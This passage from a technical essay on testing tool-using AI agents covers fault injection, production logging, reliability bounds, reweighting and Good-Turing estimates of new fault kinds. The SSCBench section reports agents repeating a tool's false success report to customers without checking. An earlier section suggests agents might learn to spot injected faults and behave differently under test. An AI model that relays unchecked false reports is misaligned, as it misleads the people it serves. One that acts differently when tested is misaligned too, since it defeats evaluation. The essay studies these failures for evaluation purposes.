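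Many of the dependencies then appear without further work. Large searches time out, logins expire during long tasks, and agents that call too often hit the rate limit. The agent can also learn to prevent errors, for example by spacing out its calls, which it can't learn if errors arrive at a fixed rate whatever it does. But the simulator needs a clock, counters and some model of how each service works, and it will still miss errors from any cause the designer leaves out.

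Randomizing causes also reduces the risk that agents learn to recognize injected faults. A timeout on a one-line lookup, just after many similar lookups have succeeded, is probably rare in real use but common under random injection. An agent might learn to recover carefully only when a fault looks out of place, and then respond badly when a real timeout follows a large search.

No published experiment appears to test whether this happens. Two related results make it plausible, though neither involves a mismatch between a fault and its task. Jakobi's evolved controllers exploited noise that was the same in every trial, and in RetryBench the name of an extra key changed GPT-5.6 Luna's choices.

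A designer could test for mismatched faults by training two small classifiers to distinguish injected faults from logged ones, one given only the error message and the other also given the task and the call. If the second classifier does much better, the mismatch is making the injected faults recognizable. The designer should then replay logged faults on the tasks where they occurred and check whether the agent recovers from them as often as from injected ones.

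### Logs that would supply the missing rates

Both the covariance and this test require records of real faults. No public production log or incident study seems to report fault rates by type of task. Yuan and colleagues come closest, reporting failure rates by benchmark, tool and model, but their data come from benchmark runs, where the mix of tasks may be very different from real use.

A company that runs agents could collect the data itself. For each task, its log would need:

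- The type of task, which a program assigns from the user's request before the first call, so that later errors can't affect the label.
- Every call, including the successful ones, with the tool, the size of the request, the age of the login and the number of recent calls.
- The service's original reply and the text that reached the model, since the harness may change or hide an error.
- A link from each retry to the call it repeats, and a shared label for all errors from the same outage.
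- The final state in the service's own records.

For sensitive tasks, the log can store the category and size of a request without its content. Staff also need to check a random sample of calls that looked successful, because most silent faults won't show up in the log alone. To separate the service's faults from the agent's, the company can have a simple script send the same few harmless calls at regular intervals. If the script's calls succeed while the agent's fail, the cause is more likely to be the task or the agent than the service.

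The share of tasks that fail because of a fault is then

$$\sum_g w_g\,f_g\,u_g$$

where w is the share of tasks of type g, f their fault rate and u the chance that the agent doesn't recover. The logs provide w and f quickly, but u takes longer because it depends on faults that have actually occurred. At a fault rate of 2%, 2,500 tasks of one type produce only about 50 faults. If the agent fails to recover from 10% of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Injection can fill this gap by repeating the logged faults on more tasks of the same type.

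## Stating a coverage claim that the evidence supports

Logs of real faults also determine how much a developer can claim about an agent. Without them, the developer can describe the faults in a training or test set but can't say how often the agent will fail in use. The table lists the main kinds of coverage claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
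| Every listed fault occurred | A record of the faults that took effect | Faults missing from the list |
| Every pair or triple of listed faults occurred | The same record, sorted by combination | Larger combinations, order and timing |
| The agent handles whole families that its training left out | Tests of versions trained without each family | Families that nobody listed |
| The agent fails in use less often than a stated rate | Independent tasks from real use and an accurate judge | Other users and later versions |
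| Few future faults will be of a new kind | A log of real faults and fixed rules for sorting them | Faults that the log misses |

The last two claims both need data from real use, but neither implies the other. An agent may rarely fail even though new kinds of fault keep appearing, or it may often fail on known faults.

### Counting the faults that took effect

Planned faults don't always occur. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Kaynar et al., 2026), 55 of the 450 runs that should have included faults had none, and in 29 of those 55 the agent made no tool call. The other 395 runs had 1,905 faults in total, in a different mix from the planned one. Most runs were assigned a single permanent fault that began with the first call, so agents that kept calling tools accumulated more faults, and the total partly measures how persistent the agents were. A developer should instead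 report how many runs each fault affected.

The same record can support a claim about pairs or triples of states. The planned 603 episodes would cover every pair of states for ten tools, but the claim holds only if every pair actually occurred.

Neither claim is much evidence of reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. For the same reason, a training set with 100 types of fault isn't necessarily better than one with ten.

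### Families that training left out

A developer can support a claim about unfamiliar faults by training a version of the agent without one fault family, testing it on that family, and repeating this for each of the others. ToolRL-DR's training left out runtime errors in this way. The training has to leave out the whole family, because a familiar timeout with new wording is a much weaker test.

Each family counts as one observation, however many runs it includes. Suppose a developer leaves out six families in turn and the agent handles all six. Even if the six were a random sample of the families in real use, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent fails on at most 39% of families, since an agent that fails on 39% would still handle six random ones about 5% of the time. In practice the designer chose the families, so the sample isn't random.

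The developer also has to define what counts as handling a fault. Showing that the agent picks the best response takes many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tested a statistical method for identifying the best recovery action. When the best action succeeded 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives, the method identified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs of each action. When the margin was 6 points, the method identified it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs of each action.

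It takes far fewer runs to show that the agent usually reaches an acceptable result. The developer should compare the agent's success rate with its rate in runs without faults, because two fault-free runs of the same model can end differently. In Kraishan's tests, they did so more than a third of the time.

### A failure rate from trials without failures

Suppose that an agent fails on a share p of tasks. If the tasks are independent, it completes n of them without failure with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tasks to bring this probability down to a = 0.05:

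$$(1-p)^n\le a\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(a)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is at most 1%, a tester needs 299 tasks with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, a limit of p takes about 3/p tasks. If one task fails, the 1% limit takes 473 tasks with no other failures.

Ruling out rare and serious failures can take an impractical amount of testing. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of one failure per 100 million miles of driving takes about 300 million miles without a failure. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concludes that autonomous vehicles would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Robotics therefore has no easier way to support this kind of claim.

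The tester also has to count earlier attempts. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tasks in a row. If a developer tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and the developer could report only that one.

The trials have to come from the operational profile, which means that each test case must be as likely in the test as it is in real use (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). A failure rate is therefore specific to a group of users. In Zhao's example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second would see a success rate of about 87%, while a user whose work is split evenly between them would see about 73%.

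Repeated runs of the same task are rarely independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read chemical hazard statements from web pages. The 270 calls covered only nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model. They put the effective number of independent observations between 9 and 267. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 calls. If all 90 were independent, its failure rate would be below 3.3% with 95% confidence. If the ten calls for each substance count as one observation, the bound is 28%. The lower count is probably closer to the truth, since all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came from a single substance.

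A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 299 runs are worth about 54 independent ones and support a bound of about 5% instead of 1%. If no run fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to calculate how much confidence remains when independence is in doubt. The simplest solution is to run more tasks instead of repeating the same ones.

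Drawing tasks at random from a large log of real use avoids part of the problem. A random sample of October's tasks supports a bound on October's failure rate even if many of those tasks shared an outage. Applying that bound to November requires assuming that the two months are alike. If October had no outages, the sample provides no evidence of how the agent handles one.

The bound also depends on how well the judge detects failures. If a judge detects only half of them, 299 apparent successes rule out only failure rates above 2%, rather than 1%. A judge can be much worse on silent faults. He et al. tested an automated tool that read the records of SSCBench runs and decided whether the agent had relied on false information. The tool caught at least 90% of these cases when the record contained contradicting evidence, but only 9% when it contained none. At a 9% detection rate, 299 apparent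 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 11%. This is another reason to check the outcome in the service's own records.

### What reweighting can repair

A tester who wants to study rare faults will inject them more often than they occur in use. The overall failure rate in the test then has no direct meaning, but the tester can correct it by giving each type of task its real share:

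$$\hat p=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the share of type i in real use, and k<sub>i</sub> is the number of failures in n<sub>i</sub> test runs of that type. Suppose that a test of the flight-booking agent gives these results:

| Type of task | Share in real use | Test runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95% | 100 | 2 |
| Timeout | 4% | 100 | 10 |
| False report of success | 1% | 100 | 60 |

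The agent failed in 24% of the test runs, but the reweighted estimate is only 2.9%. The test also shows clearly that false reports of success are a serious weakness, whereas a random sample of 300 tasks from real use would have included only about three such reports.

Getting this extra detail widens the margin of error for the reweighted figure to about 2.6 percentage points either way, compared with 1.9 for a random sample of the same size. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary tasks, which make up 95% of real use but only a third of the test.

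Reweighting can't help with a fault that never occurred in the test, because there is no result to weight. Suppose that, of the 95% of tasks without a known fault, 2 percentage points had outdated prices that nobody noticed. The test contains no such tasks, so the agent's failure rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. The estimate then becomes a range from 2.9% to 4.9%, before accounting for sampling error.

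A formula can hide this gap. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure rate of software that has passed all its tests as

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{2+t_i}$$

where t<sub>i</sub> is the number of successful tests of type i. With no tests, a type counts as failing half the time. The outdated prices would add exactly 1 percentage point, but that figure comes entirely from the starting assumption. It is a reasonable placeholder as long as nobody presents it as a measurement.

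The shares may also be wrong. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard statement. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range of estimated failure rates for a vote among the three models widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. A developer without good logs can vary the assumed shares in the same way and report the resulting range.

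Weighting each fault correctly isn't enough if the test attaches faults to the wrong tasks. In the earlier example of ordinary and difficult tasks, injecting faults at the right overall rate still gave less than half the true failure rate. The weights therefore have to apply to combinations of task and fault. They may also differ between agents, since an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults.

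Reweighting is easier when engineers can measure how often each case occurs. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for testing neural networks against hardware faults, flips individual bits in the numbers a network uses. It divides those numbers into intervals and weights each interval by how often its values occur when the network runs normally. An agent developer can't use a simulator to measure how often each tool fault occurs, because that depends on outside services and their users.

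### Estimating how many faults will be of a new kind

A log of real faults also contains some information about faults that have not yet occurred. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the relevant method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Their estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where n is the number of observations and f<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once.

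If a company has logged 1,000 production faults, and 25 kinds appear only once, the Good-Turing estimate is that about 2.5% of the next faults will be of a new kind. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain why this works by treating each logged fault in turn as if it were the next one. It counts as new if none of the other 999 faults is of the same kind. This is true of 25 of the 1,000 faults, or 2.5%.

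In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzers, which are programs that find bugs by feeding other software large numbers of random inputs. Böhme treated each path through the code as an ecologist would treat a species. In one test of a widely used image library, 447 paths had occurred exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was less than 1 in a million.

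No input had crashed the library. An input that exposes an undiscovered bug would belong to a new species, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a bug. This holds only for bugs that the testing software can detect and inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares the second restriction to a net that can't catch insects smaller than its mesh.

The same limit makes the estimate misleading for injected faults. A program that draws 1,000 faults evenly from AgentRobustBench's 22 types will produce each type about 45 times. No type will appear just once, so the estimate is zero. That is correct for the program, which has no other types to produce, but real services may still produce many other faults. If a language model invents the faults, the estimate can show how soon the model starts to repeat itself, but it still measures only the model's output.

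Even that use is doubtful when the generator changes during training, as NoisyAgent's does when it raises the difficulty. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains why testers can't directly estimate the chance of an undiscovered bug when a fuzzer adapts to earlier results.

For real faults, the 2.5% describes the share of future faults that will be of a new kind, not the number of kinds still unseen. To estimate that number, Böhme uses a formula from ecology, approximately f<sub>1</sub>²/(2f<sub>2</sub>), where f<sub>2</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the company's log has ten of those, the estimate is about 31 unseen kinds, which statisticians regard as a lower bound. So dozens of kinds can remain unseen even when few future faults will be of a new kind. Some of them may also be serious, because the estimate doesn't account for how much harm a fault does.

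A sample of 1,000 faults leaves considerable uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds. With 95% confidence, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(80)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 faults this is about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee covers anything from zero to nearly 19%. The typical error is much smaller, at most about 3 points for a sample of this size, according to a result that Böhme cites. That is still larger than the estimate of 2.5%, so the company can reasonably say that new kinds will be uncommon, but not that they will make up less than 3% of faults.

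#### How finely to divide the kinds

The same log can give different estimates, depending on what counts as a kind of fault. If the company sorts its 1,000 faults into eight broad families, each family may appear many times, giving an estimate of zero. If it also distinguishes faults by the tool, the task and the position of the call, 300 combinations might appear only once, and the estimate rises to 30%.

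*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a related effect in 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each finer division, more of the data fell into kinds with too few examples.

Pal and colleagues also found that about 95% of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples, both in another set of sensor recordings and in data from 275 hospital admissions. They interpret the match as a sign of a general pattern. But they chose how finely to divide each dataset, and a different choice would have changed the figures. They also calculated these shares from the observed frequencies, which give unseen kinds a share of zero, so the results are not strictly Good-Turing estimates.

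The company can group tool faults by the same rule it uses for training cases, counting two faults as one kind if they give the agent the same information and call for the same response. It should set this rule before counting, because merging or splitting kinds afterwards would let it get almost any estimate it likes.

#### Faults that arrive together

The estimate assumes that each fault is an independent draw, but real faults often come in bursts. If a new kind of outage makes an agent fail and retry 50 times, the log contains 50 faults of that kind, so it doesn't count as a kind seen only once. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a process that usually repeats its previous value. The estimate can be close to zero even when at least three quarters of the probability belongs to values that have never appeared. They correct for this by also leaving out an observation's neighbors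 when checking whether it is new. A company that has labeled its errors by outage can instead count each outage once.

The estimate can also be too high when one run reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the 100th test reaches a long, unexplored section of code. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 tests gives 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, and the three they find give an estimate of 3%. In experiments on real software, this cut the median error to a fifth. A company that samples whole tasks should likewise count the tasks that contain a fault seen only once, not the individual faults.

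Even a careful estimate covers only faults the log records. The company can make a rough, separate estimate of silent faults from the ones staff find in their random checks of successful calls.

### Why one injected fault can be two different tests

Injected faults can still support comparisons between agents if the agents face the same test. He et al. examined this condition in SSCBench, published in October 2026. They injected the benchmark's four types of silent fault in 1,191 runs across five configurations, each with a different model. An agent can discover each of these faults in time, so the runs tested whether it did.

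For two of the faults, the answer never varied. When the benchmark moved a customer's return flight to before the outbound one, the same reply contained the correct outbound date, so every agent immediately had evidence of the fault. The agents still used the wrong return date in all 149 runs that He and colleagues analyzed.

The result was very different when the tool suppressed a change to a reservation but still reported success. The agent could discover this only by looking up the reservation again, and the models differed in whether and when they did so:

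| Model | Saw the evidence before relying on the report (%) | Saw it afterwards (%) | Never saw it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 83 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 80 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 22 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In 101 of these 141 runs, the agent adopted the fault, meaning that it treated the false report as true, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of the 101, it never saw contradicting evidence. It saw such evidence before first using the false information in only 17 runs, and afterwards in the remaining 27.

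Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both adopted the fault in every run, but for different reasons. Terra usually told the customer before checking, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked. The test therefore shows that DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't look for evidence, but not whether it would have ignored evidence it had seen. Overall, agents adopted the fault in 72% of runs, but in only 30% of the 57 runs where they saw the evidence first. Most of those 57 runs came from Luna and DeepSeek Flash, so the two percentages also cover different mixes of models.

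In Peng and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, once the program sets the friction under the puck to 0.7, that value affects every push, whichever policy controls the arm. A policy has to push the puck to learn about the friction, but it can't do the task without pushing. A language-model agent, however, can complete a conversation without ever looking up the reservation, so which test it takes depends on its own choices.

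Small changes to the tools can also alter the test. In a matched comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. Agents then saw the evidence in time in none of the 115 runs, down from 54, and adopted the fault in all 115, up from 76. The same model on the same case sometimes saw the evidence in time in one run but not in another.

A claim that an agent ignores contradicting evidence should be based only on runs in which the agent saw that evidence before acting. Saying that the agent "recovers" can also mislead. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end, but the customer had already received the wrong information, and a change of mind doesn't undo any action the agent has already taken.

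### The same results, overstated and supported

Suppose that the company behind the flight-booking agent wants to publish its results. An overstated claim might read:

> The agent has trained on 12 kinds of tool fault in 50,000 combinations and recovers from 96% of them. It is ready for real-world tool failures.

The first sentence doesn't say whether the faults took effect or who judged the recoveries. The second makes a claim about real use, but injected faults alone can't support it. With the right data, the company could instead write:

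> Staff randomly selected 500 of the customer booking tasks that version 3 of the agent handled in October and checked them against the airline's records. One ended in a wrong booking, a duplicate booking or a false confirmation. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of October's tasks failed in these ways. The figure applies to later months only if the model, tools, requests and faults stay similar. In separate tests, each of 12 listed faults took effect in at least 50 runs. Version 3 recovered from changed data formats in 55 of 60 runs, compared with 41 of 60 for a version trained without any. The tests did not include outdated search results. October's log contains 1,000 faults from separate incidents. Under sorting rules that the company fixed in September, 25 of these faults were each the only one of their kind, so roughly 2.5% of future logged faults may be of a new kind. The log misses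 most silent faults.

The supported version is much longer and less impressive, but another team could check every figure in it. Zhao recommends that coverage claims also name the changes that would require a new assessment, such as a new model or system prompt.

A reviewer can test a coverage claim with these questions:

- Does the claim describe the faults in a test, the agent's behavior in a simulator, or failures in real use?
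- How many runs did each fault actually affect?
- Did training leave out whole fault families, or only new versions of familiar faults?
- Do the tasks come from real use? If the developer reweighted the results, where do the weights come from, and which faults have no test runs at all?
- How many different tasks and incidents lie behind the number of runs, and how many earlier versions failed the same test?
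- Who or what judged the outcomes, and how many silent failures would that judge miss?
- If the claim compares agents, did they see the same evidence before they acted?
- If the claim mentions unseen faults, does the estimate use real faults and sorting rules fixed in advance?
- Which users, tools and versions does the claim cover, and when does it expire?
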